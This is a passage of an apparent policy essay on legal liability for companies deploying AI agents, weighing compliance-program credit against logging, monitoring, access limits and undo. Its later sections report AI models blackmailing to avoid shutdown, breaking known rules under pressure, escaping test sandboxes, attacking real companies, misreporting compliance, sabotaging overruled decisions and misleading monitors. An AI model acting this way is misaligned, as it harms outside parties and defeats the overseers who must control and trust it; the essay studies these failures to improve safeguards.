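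Companies can also record what AI agents do more easily than what employees do. An employer can't follow a sales manager to every lunch with a competitor, but a deployer can log every command its agent sends and every reply it receives. Although this lowers the cost of monitoring, the main obstacle in the example was that records can show who caused the harm, and more complete records leave less doubt about that.

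However, a cloud provider, the developer or the other party to a transaction may also hold records of the same events. In the timber case, the rival furniture maker has the messages too. If outsiders could use those records to trace most of the harm, the deployer would gain little by keeping none of its own.

Monitoring also prevents harm differently when the worker is software. It works on brokers partly because they fear being caught. Arlen and Kraakman point out that under strict liability, a firm may announce monitoring and then not carry it out, because the announcement itself deters misconduct. They add that employees who realize this will ignore the threat. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so monitoring it is useful mainly because someone can stop a harmful act or correct the fault that led to it.

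If a monitor blocks a deletion, there is no victim to compensate, so a strictly liable company has good reason to use one, just as it has good reason to limit access. It has far less reason to search last month's logs for unnoticed harm, even though this might reveal a fault that is still hurting people.

### Deleting the logs, or having to keep them

A company could try to get the benefits of monitoring without the legal exposure by watching its agents live and deleting the logs after a week. Suppose this cut the chance of a loss to 6 percent, but outsiders could trace only 30 percent of the harm. The company would expect to pay $1.8 million in damages and $1 million for monitoring, or $2.8 million in total. This is slightly less than the $3 million it would expect to pay if it did nothing, so it would monitor.

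On these figures, short retention gives society the same $3 million gain as monitoring with full records, but victims recover less than a third of their losses. The figures are also favorable to short retention, because engineers often need old logs to understand faults that develop slowly. If live monitoring alone reduced the chance of a loss only to 7 percent, the company would expect to pay $3.1 million and would go back to doing nothing.

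A legal privilege for a company's own investigations would have a similar effect. By the end of 1996, at least eighteen American states had some form of environmental audit privilege, which generally kept a company's audit reports out of court. Arlen and Kraakman criticize these laws because they shield guilty employees and make the government spend money to rediscover what the company already knows. Shielding the wrongdoer matters less when it is an AI agent, which nobody can prosecute. But the government would still have to repeat the company's investigation, and the privilege would also keep the best evidence from victims.

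Mandatory logging would take away the deployer's choice of whether to keep records. If the required logs allowed outsiders to trace 80 percent of harm whether or not the deployer read them, the deployer would expect to pay $8 million a year without monitoring and $5.8 million with it. It would therefore monitor, and the access limits would again pay for themselves. But a log doesn't help a victim who never suspects that an AI agent was involved. If too few victims asked for the logs, the share of harm traced could remain below 58 percent, the level at which monitoring starts to save the deployer money.

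Courts could make short retention less attractive without a logging law. When a deployer has no records, a court could presume that its agent caused the loss unless the deployer proves otherwise. This wouldn't require a regulator to inspect anyone's files. But it would make some deployers pay for losses their agents didn't cause, so courts would probably want some independent evidence that the agent was involved. Like a logging law, the presumption would give companies a reason to keep records but not necessarily to read them.

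### Demands for immediate disclosure

The White House has concentrated on reporting. In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted a charter in the middle of the month, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a 120-day timetable had started.

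On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force addressed this warning to developers and did not specify the consequences of ignoring it (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A developer may not know about an incident that appears only in a customer's logs, so much of what deployers see could go undisclosed.

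If the demand did cover the example company, it could make the company less willing to monitor. Suppose monitoring revealed all the harm and the company reported it as required. Monitoring would cost $7 million a year ($6 million in damages and $1 million for staff), while not monitoring would still cost $3 million. A duty to disclose known incidents therefore needs a penalty for failing to monitor, or a rule that lets outsiders find the harm without the company's help.

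According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from Emergent, which sells AI tools for building apps, the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. This is closer to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend, as long as victims can still claim damages. But it will encourage reporting only if companies expect to pay more by staying silent. A company that thinks a hidden incident has a 30 percent chance of coming out would still expect to pay less by hiding it, even if reporting halved the penalty.

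## What companies did when written policies earned legal credit

Companies can earn legal credit by reporting incidents, which reduces their penalties. American law has more experience with compliance credit, a legal defense or reduced penalty for having a compliance program. Such a program consists of the rules, training, checks and discipline a company uses to keep its staff within the law. The judges in *Limpus* gave the bus company no credit for its card, but since 1991 courts and agencies have given companies considerable credit for more elaborate versions of it. Researchers have studied what those programs achieved.

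### What earns the credit

| Rule | What the company gains | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| US sentencing guidelines for organizations (1991) | A lower criminal fine | An effective program that meets seven requirements |
| *Faragher* and *Ellerth* (1998) | No liability for some harassment by supervisors | Reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and an employee who unreasonably failed to use its procedures |
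| *Kolstad* (1999) | No punitive damages for a manager's discrimination | Good-faith efforts to obey discrimination law |
| "Unpreventable employee misconduct" | No penalty for a workplace safety violation | Safety rules that it wrote, taught, checked and enforced |
| US Justice Department charging policy (1999) | A settlement, or no charges | A program that is well designed, sincerely applied and works in practice |
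| UK offense of failing to prevent fraud (2025) | Acquittal | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud |

The sentencing guidelines became a model for the Justice Department and other federal agencies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) requires an effective program to have written standards and internal controls, board oversight, a senior person in charge, training, monitoring, a safe way for staff to report wrongdoing, and discipline. The company must also keep known offenders out of positions of authority and correct whatever allowed an offense to happen. A written policy alone would satisfy only part of the first requirement.

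The credit lowers a convicted company's score, which sets the range of its fine as a multiple of a base amount. The score starts at 5 points, which means a fine of $10 million to $20 million if the base is $10 million. An effective program takes off 3 points, which lowers the range to between $4 million and $8 million. Promptly reporting the offense before the government is about to find it, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility together take off 5 points, which lowers the range to between $500,000 and $2 million. The range doesn't fall any further for scores below zero, so a company that did all three would face the same range whether or not it had a program. Reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility therefore reduce the fine more than a program does. A company also loses the credit for its program if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it.

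The harassment defense comes from two 1998 Supreme Court cases. An employer is still strictly liable if a supervisor uses official power against an employee, for example by firing her. If he only makes her working life hostile, the employer can escape liability by proving both things in the table. Boca Raton, the defendant in *Faragher*, had a policy against harassment but lost. It had never distributed the policy to its beach lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher.

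A year later, *Kolstad* gave employers some protection from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. The employee can still recover ordinary damages, so the result resembles the mixed regime, with punitive damages as the heavier penalty.

The workplace-safety defense requires more evidence of enforcement. A company that OSHA has cited must prove that it had a rule against what the worker did, taught workers the rule, checked for violations and disciplined workers when it found them. A company that has never disciplined anyone under the rule will have trouble using the defense. The defense has no effect on workers' compensation.

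Since a 1999 memorandum, federal prosecutors have considered compliance programs when deciding whether to charge companies, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a Sentencing Commission history (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). In September 2024, the Justice Department added questions about AI to its guidance for these decisions. Prosecutors may now ask what controls keep a company's AI systems reliable and lawful, whether the company tests them, what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess them, and how quickly it can detect and correct their bad decisions. A deployer could answer the question about controls with a written policy, but it would need logs and test results to show how quickly it catches mistakes.

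The British offense resembles employer liability with a compliance defense. It took effect in September 2025 and makes a large company guilty if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit it, even if its managers knew nothing. The company has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. According to the government's guidance, following that guidance exactly does not guarantee an acquittal. A person must commit the fraud, so a deployer can presumably be liable for fraud by people using its AI agents, but not for what the agents do themselves.

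### Why courts might reward paper

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that such credit leads companies to adopt compliance programs that look good in court. A judge examines a program only after it has failed to stop at least one violation, and must decide whether it was a sound program that failed by chance or one that existed for show. Both kinds have a code of conduct, a hotline, a compliance officer and training records. They differ in ways that outsiders can't easily see, such as whether the company disciplines a manager who breaks the rules but brings in a lot of business.

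A company that profits from violations can therefore buy the visible parts of a program, which cost much less than changing how it does business. Krawiec adds that honest companies waste money too. Any large company will have an occasional violation, and a court may treat the company harshly if its program is less extensive than its competitors'. So even a company whose managers already take the law seriously has to buy the codes and courses. The lawyers, consultants and trainers who sell them have an interest in telling companies they need them.

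In *Organizational Misconduct* (2005), Krawiec concedes that courts could distinguish real programs from cosmetic ones with enough time and money, but thinks the public has shown no willingness to pay for that. She would keep strict liability and reduce penalties only for companies that find wrongdoing, report it and cooperate. She accepts that strict liability can discourage monitoring, but thinks a duty to have a good program has a worse version of the same problem, because employees can tell when the monitoring is for show and will not fear it.

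Lauren Edelman, a sociologist, explained how judges come to accept these programs in the first place. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with grievance procedures that imitated courts, and recommended them as protection against lawsuits before many courts had agreed. Once most large employers had such procedures, a judge who wanted to know what a reasonable employer does could look around and find them. Employers had helped to write the standard by which courts then judged them. (A judge who asked today what a reasonable deployer of AI agents does would find a great many usage policies.)

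In a 1999 study that Krawiec summarizes, Edelman and colleagues found 116 cases since 1986 in which an employer had relied on its grievance procedure as a defense to a harassment claim. In 91 percent of them, the court indicated that a well-designed procedure would protect an employer, and in about a third of those, the employer's procedure did. A larger 2011 study by Edelman and others examined about a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more likely over time to treat such procedures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

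Courts continued to give employers credit for written policies after 1998. Krawiec quotes a federal appeals court that said an employer's harassment policy "militates strongly in favor" of finding that it took reasonable care, unless there is evidence that the employer acted in bad faith or the policy was defective. The employee must then show that the policy exists only on paper, although the employer has the records. Krawiec also cites surveys in which only 2 to 15 percent of harassed employees used their employer's complaint procedure. Many expected retaliation or thought nobody would believe them. An employee loses her claim if a court finds her failure to complain unreasonable, so a procedure that employees are afraid to use may protect the company better than one they trust.

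### Whether companies with programs break fewer laws

Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of program the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed that it reduced violations.

The earliest study, by M. Cash Mathews, compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with four federal agencies' actions against them between 1973 and 1980. The codes had little relationship to the number of violations. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the corporation's reputation had more violations, and Mathews suggested that law-abiding companies may have felt less need to convince anyone of their good name.

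*Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall and Wagner, 1997) studied serious environmental violations at 80 American industrial companies. Companies in less profitable industries had more violations. A company's ethical climate mattered only in combination with other factors, such as its size and structure.

In 2002, McKendall and other colleagues tested the assumptions of the sentencing guidelines more directly. They followed companies over time and compared the parts of a compliance program each had adopted with its OSHA violations. According to Krawiec, the programs did not reduce violations, and companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations, the kind most likely to involve senior managers. McKendall and her colleagues thought some companies might be using their programs to hide what managers were doing, or to reduce the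 penalty for it.

That is one possible explanation. Another is that a company that keeps breaking safety rules has more reason than others to set up a program, and inspectors have more reason to visit it. All three studies also counted only violations that authorities had detected. If a program exposes hidden wrongdoing, it can make a company's record look worse while its conduct improves. This is less of a problem with safety violations that inspectors find themselves than with offenses that surface through a company's own files.

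### Harassment programs

Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev had better data on harassment programs. According to the Harvard Gazette (2019), they combined a survey of 805 companies, covering 1971 to 2002, with the annual figures on race and sex that private employers send to the federal government. They could not observe harassment, so they looked at how the share of women in management changed after a company adopted a program. Women often leave a job after being harassed, so a program that reduced harassment should have raised that share.

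Dobbin and Kalev's *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019) found that results depended on the type of program. The share of women managers fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, which Dobbin and Kalev connect with surveys in which employees who complained suffered retaliation. Training for ordinary employees, which tends to treat them as suspects, could also backfire. Training for managers, which treats them as victims' allies and teaches them when to step in, had good results. In a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by BusinessDay, Dobbin and Kalev reported that manager training increased the share of white women in management by more than 6 percent, of African American and Asian American women by 5 percent, and of Latinas by 2 percent.

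So a policy with a complaint procedure, the measure the Supreme Court had singled out in 1998, was among those with bad results. Dobbin and Kalev (2020) write that the two rulings seemed good for both companies and employees at the time, because companies could protect themselves by adopting programs that were supposed to help victims. Every Fortune 500 company that Dobbin and Kalev had looked at had a grievance procedure.

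Comparing each company with its own past removes many of the differences between companies that complicated the older studies, but other problems remain. A company might adopt a grievance procedure just after a scandal, when women were leaving anyway. The share of women in management also depends on much besides harassment.

An earlier paper by Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly, based on similar data, found that diversity training was followed by more white women in management at federal contractors, which have affirmative-action obligations to the government, but by fewer white women and fewer black women in management at companies without such obligations. Affirmative-action plans, diversity committees and staff responsible for results generally did better than training. The contractors' training may have been more than a formality because an outside authority could ask about their results.

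### Half-built systems and weak measurements

In Australia, the pressure to set up compliance programs came instead from the competition regulator, which had encouraged them since 1991 and sometimes forced companies to adopt them. Parker and Nielsen, in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously* (2006), surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about their systems for complying with competition and consumer law. Most had only partially implemented these systems, though companies that had faced enforcement action had generally implemented more. The companies were reporting on themselves, so actual implementation was probably no better than the survey found.

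In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), Hui Chen, who had been the Justice Department's first compliance expert, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School wrote that companies often measure the success of training by how many employees complete it. A 95 percent completion rate does not show whether the training changed anyone's behavior. In an industry survey they cited, only about 70 percent of companies tried to measure whether their programs worked, and only about a third of those were confident that they were measuring the right things.

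This supports Krawiec's argument in a way she did not emphasize. She worried that companies know their programs are ineffective and judges do not. Many companies apparently don't know either, in which case a judge can't learn much from their records. An AI deployer would make the same mistake if it counted how many of its agents had a safety instruction in their system prompts without checking whether they followed it.

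Parker's *Regulator-required corporate compliance program audits* examines outside audits that Australian companies agreed to in settlements with two regulators. It concludes that the audits were valuable mainly because they made managers review their compliance programs. That is useful, but it is not the same as showing a regulator that a program works.

### Eleven companies in thirty years

Between 1992 and 2021, American federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations. Grilli and colleagues report that 11 of them received the sentencing reduction for having an effective compliance program and 89.6 percent had no program at all.

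The figure of 11 overstates how strict the courts were. Fewer than half of the 4,946 went through the scoring formula, because it doesn't cover some offenses, such as environmental crimes, and judges can skip it if a company can't pay a fine. The companies that did go through it were seldom the kind that has a compliance department. About 70 percent of all the convicted organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and in a company that small the offender is often the owner or a senior manager, which usually rules out the credit.

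None of the 11 had reported its own offense, and seven had also received extra points because someone with authority had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. Six had fewer than 50 employees. The court files did not describe their programs in enough detail for the Commission to say why the judges had given them credit.

Recent numbers are similar. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025. Courts used the formula for 36 of them, and one of those 36 had an effective program.

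The Commission suggests that the lack of a program may contribute to prosecutions. If so, that could be because programs prevent crime, or because prosecutors are more lenient with companies that have them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they leave out every company that avoided a conviction through a settlement. Krawiec argues that companies receive most of the credit for their programs in such settlements. Large companies can usually negotiate, and she found that their programs played an important part in the agreements they reached. A company that can negotiate therefore shouldn't conclude from the figure of 11 that its program is worth nothing.

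### The case for credit

Some programs seem to work, and the research gives a rough idea of which. In the American data, manager training and staff accountable for results did better than policies and complaint forms. A study of large companies by Gary Weaver and colleagues, cited by Krawiec, found that top managers' commitment mattered more than outside pressure. Drawing on surveys by business-ethics organizations, Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* concludes that programs have statistically been "at least somewhat successful." Such surveys usually ask employees what they have seen, and employees at a company with an active ethics program may answer differently for reasons other than the program's effects. But the surveys can pick up misconduct that no agency detected, which the studies of violations cannot.

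Robert Luskin, a lawyer at a firm that represents companies, makes an argument that does not depend on these studies. In *Caring About Corporate “Due Care”* (2020), he points out that courts justify convicting companies for their employees' crimes mainly as a way to make companies take care. He argues that convicting a company that has already taken all reasonable care therefore serves no purpose. He cites *Faragher*, *Ellerth* and *Kolstad* as signs that the Supreme Court sees this, and accepts that the data on whether programs work are inconclusive. He limits the argument to criminal law, where it is more persuasive than it would be for damages. But the argument assumes that courts can recognize reasonable care, which Krawiec disputes.

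Credit might also offset the disincentive to monitor that Arlen described, but the evidence is thin and somewhat discouraging. Krawiec cites a National Conference of State Legislatures study of state laws that keep environmental audits out of court. More than three-quarters of the companies surveyed said they did audits whether or not a state had such a law. Most did not report the violations they found, even in states that protected their audits. These companies may have been unusually careful, or wanted to seem so. Still, the legal protection does not appear to have changed their behavior much.

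### Separating three claims

Critics of compliance credit tend not to separate three claims: that policies do nothing, that courts cannot tell good programs from bad, and that credit leads companies to comply only on paper. A legislature would need to know which is true, because it should ignore policies if they do nothing, but could ask for better evidence if courts cannot judge them.

The studies did not find fewer violations, but this does not show that the programs had no effect, particularly since a count of detected offenses is a rough measure. Dobbin and Kalev found effects in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs make no difference. For example, a harassment policy that leads to retaliation is worse than one with no effect.

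There is more evidence that courts have trouble telling good programs from bad. Judges accepted grievance procedures as evidence of reasonable care for years, and the best available study links those procedures to worse results for women. But courts sometimes reject weak programs. Boca Raton lost because its lifeguards never received its policy. In 2018, an English jury rejected a similar defense under a bribery law and convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company that had reported the bribes itself. The company had argued that its general rules on honesty and its payment controls were enough for its size. Judges and juries seem to do better when the rule requires them to ask whether anyone received, checked or enforced the policy, as the workplace-safety defense does.

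Courts might also find it easier to judge whether a written rule changes the behavior of an AI agent than that of an employee. If the model was still available, an expert could run it on the same kind of task a thousand times with the written prohibition and a thousand times without it to see whether it behaves differently. The same test is impossible for a purchasing manager, because nobody can send him back to the same negotiation without the company's antitrust policy.

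The claim that credit itself causes paper compliance is plausible but the least well established. Consistent with it, Weaver and colleagues found that outside pressures such as the sentencing guidelines tended to produce formal changes, like new codes of ethics, that companies did not build into their daily work. Edelman's history fits the claim less well, because employers adopted grievance procedures before most courts gave them credit for it, partly in the hope that courts would. The bus company in *Limpus* also printed its card without any such credit. Companies write rules because rules are cheap, tell honest employees what to do and reassure customers. They would still write them without the credit, but would have less reason to stop there.

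None of these studies compares strictly liable companies that get no credit for written policies with similar companies that do get credit. California harassment law might allow such a comparison, because the state holds employers strictly liable for harassment by supervisors and does not recognize the federal defense. The comparison would be imperfect, because California courts can reduce the damages of an employee who unreasonably failed to use her employer's procedures, the state requires many employers to provide harassment training, and the same employers are also subject to federal law.

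Workers' compensation is the largest American example of liability without a compliance defense, but studies of it use negligence as the comparison, not a system that gives companies legal credit for written policies.

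## How AI agents respond to written prohibitions, and what else deployers can do

An instruction to an AI agent can prevent harm directly because it is part of the input the model uses to produce its next action, whereas a rule in a staff handbook prevents harm only if employees remember it and choose to obey it. Experiments give some idea of which instructions work.

### Rules in the request and rules in the files

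In 2025, Anthropic published simulations in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and explicit instructions often failed to stop them. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in these tests, after Anthropic changed its training methods and data.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ordinary office tasks in *Unfinished-Bench*. They ran 12 open models, which anyone can download, a total of 13,968 times in seven invented organizations. In each of the 97 scenarios, finishing the task would break a rule. The agent might be asked to pay a grant that lacks a second signature, or to delete mailboxes that lawyers need for a court case. The person who could approve an exception is away, so an agent that follows the rule has to stop and report that the work is unfinished.

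In one version of each task, the user stated the rule in the request. In another, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the request pointed to. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also ran both versions with added pressure to finish. In those runs, the request told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule, averaged over the 12 models.

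| Where the agent finds the rule | No added pressure | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually read the rules they broke. In 98.3 percent of violations under pressure, the agent had been shown the document's rule before it first used a work tool. In a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it in 87 of 98 cases. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason for going ahead.

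The experiment compares two places to put a rule, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of having a rule at all. A third version had no rule, but its circumstances also made the act permissible. Since an agent could finish these tasks only by doing the forbidden thing, an agent with no reason to stop would presumably have done it in most runs. If so, a rule in the request prevented most violations.

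A deployer can get much of this benefit with little effort by copying the relevant rule into the request. It has a reason to do so if it is liable regardless of what its documents forbid. It may have less reason if it gets compliance credit for having a policy, because it may get as much credit when the policy sits in a document that the agent reads and disregards. But the person making a request often won't know which rules apply, and the seven invented organizations had 471 internal documents between them.

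An agent that met 1,000 such conflicts a year would still break the rule 47 times at the lower rate in the table's first row, and 85 times under pressure to finish. Deployers commonly create that pressure themselves, because the standard advice on writing prompts is to tell an agent to continue until the task is done. Half of the additional violations under pressure came before the software sent the agent back to work for the first time. The bus company in *Limpus* had given its drivers similarly mixed orders.

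These rates come from tasks designed to create a conflict, so they don't show how often agents break rules in normal use. The study also left out the leading commercial models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) also tested for this behavior in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, using 40 scenarios designed to catch agents that understand a rule and break it to improve a performance target. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) grade agents' reasoning on a scale that includes "ambivalent bargaining", with the example "It is forbidden, but maybe I can check if an exception applies". In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents most often broke rules by using an emergency procedure when there was no emergency.

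Commercial models can also put a user's request ahead of a rule in the files. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an assistant on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his startup. In a note in the files, a lawyer had told him not to send investors a payout notice until she approved the figure. The agent sent the notice to all 11 investors. At the founder's request, it also removed a line showing a $35,000 payment to him, although it had read the company's records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognized the problem and declined to send the notice. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so their transcripts can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

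### The testing incidents of 2026

In the year's best-known incidents, agents got into other organizations' systems during their developers' tests. Most of the public information about the agents' instructions concerns Anthropic, whose prompts mostly did not forbid what its agents did.

In July, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. According to Willison (2026), the models were trying to get the solutions to the test they were taking. Lee, Hwang and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, write that the agents had been trained to persist, rarely gave up, and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

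In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from that search. In each, an outside partner had built an exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment. No prompt limited where the model could look.

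Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

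In July, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had received false information. It also thought a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. By September, it had changed its mind about the first point and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

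Anthropic's follow-up tests also weaken the second point. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Evidence that the environment was real, however, had little effect on Mythos 5 until it was unmistakable. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Those models always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates might be lower against real targets.

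Mythos 5 also caused problems in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran it 43 times on a similar exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of those runs, it took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The fake police tip was less serious, but it better illustrates a gap in written rules. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and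 submitted an invented tip from someone who might have seen a suspect. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

An employer who hired a temp to try out websites would not think to add "don't invent evidence about a murder", because they can rely on a temp to know that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists other acts of this kind by AI models, some on US government websites, and describes the real-world effects as minimal.

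*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, which included stronger isolation and a program that monitors test runs, blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they take effect, and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to check that each exercise has a solution, and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). After the police tip, it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such acts.

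Anthropic and OpenAI were both developer and deployer here, and Anthropic was running models without the safeguards it ships to customers. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. An ordinary deployer can still use most of the same measures.

### Choosing and testing the model

In *Unfinished-Bench*, the choice of model made an even larger difference than where the rule was placed. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in nearly 90 percent. Newer models from the same developer can also be safer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, reports that Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, had a destructive action rate of 40 to 48 percent in one set of difficult coding tests. The rate for the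 later Mythos Preview was 18 to 25 percent.

But a model that does well in one test may do badly in another. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an agent objected to a decision, and a project leader told it the decision was final. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Opus 4.7 interfered in only two, but it attacked a real company during Anthropic's exercises. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models.

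A court could easily establish which model a deployer chose. It would need the model's results on tasks like the deployer's own to judge whether the choice was sensible, and the deployer may have to produce those results itself.

Such tests should use the deployer's own documents, tools and standing instructions, since each can change the result. They also need enough runs to catch rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks, 20 runs will show no violation 82 percent of the time, and 300 runs will show none about 5 percent of the time. An expert witness could often repeat the tests, so a court can check this measure better than most other measures.

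Testing doesn't fix the problems it finds, and it misses others. Anthropic tests its models far more than most deployers could, but it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation.

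### Limiting access, requiring confirmation and allowing undo

Narrow credentials limit the harm an agent can do even if it ignores every instruction. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. This is a judgment in hindsight, not an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute because the agents could not have attacked companies they had no way to reach. OpenAI's incident shows that a very capable model can sometimes break through a barrier. Most deployers' agents aren't spending hours on hacking exercises, so an ordinary barrier should protect those deployers better.

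*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without narrow access. The agents had email accounts and full control of their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. The study had no comparison group with restricted access, so it can't show how much restriction would have helped. In one case, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email program to keep a secret. Narrow access therefore works best when the agent also has the tools its task requires.

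Deployers should check in particular whether an agent has emergency powers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues had a language model classify 178 violations, and it classified 52 as cases where the agent used an exception procedure after the normal route was blocked. The documents explained when staff could use these procedures, but the tools accepted the command from anyone who gave a reason. Removing the option from the agent's account would have prevented the agent from using them, and a court could easily check whether the account had the option.

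Requiring confirmation before an irreversible act should help for the same reason, as long as the confirmation comes from outside the agent, because an instruction to get approval first is only another written rule. In one *Unfinished-Bench* run, a model submitted a regulatory filing after falsely noting that the chief financial officer had approved it by email. The tool could not check the note. Another model tried to sign under an employee's name. The tool blocked the attempt, but the agent later completed the task through an emergency option.

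These cases show how a weak confirmation step fails, but they are only indirect evidence that a strong one works. Confirmation also depends on the person reading each request before approving it. A court could see from the logs that an engineer approved each deletion, but not whether he read the requests. The timing of the approvals would help a little, since someone who approved four hundred requests in an hour can't have read many of them.

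The ability to undo an agent's actions doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. A delay before deletion would have made the PocketOS incident a minor nuisance. A court can also test for this ability fairly directly, by asking whether the company has ever restored its systems from a backup and whether the agent's credentials could have deleted that backup.

Deployers can undo deletions and changed settings, but not disclosures. In another benchmark run, an agent published a status update without the required approval, and it went to 6,412 email subscribers. Nobody can recall those emails, or data that an intruder has already copied. A deployer can hold outgoing messages for an hour before sending them, which gives someone time to notice a mistake.

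### Monitoring

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for monitoring. In 60 of the 178 classified violations, the agent falsely reported that it had followed the rule. In 67, it disclosed the violation, with or without an excuse. In most of the others, it described what it had done without mentioning that a rule forbade it. One agent's final report listed the status update as a draft awaiting approval. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents report tasks as finished when the computer's state showed they were not. A monitor therefore needs to check what happened in the systems the agent used.

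Anthropic later tested its monitors on its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an act before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. The protections built into its product Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and those in the autonomous mode of Anthropic's coding tool would have stopped two. Other monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

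The company tested its own products on cases it already knew about, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors work. The method is still useful to a court because an expert could replay a known incident through a deployer's monitor and see whether it raised an alarm. That would be more informative than a document stating that the deployer monitors its agents.

Searching old records is harder. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the January incident. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for closer review. The two companies that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions and probably would not have learned of them if Anthropic had not looked. Strict liability can make a firm reluctant to uncover hidden wrongs like these.

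### What only developers can correct

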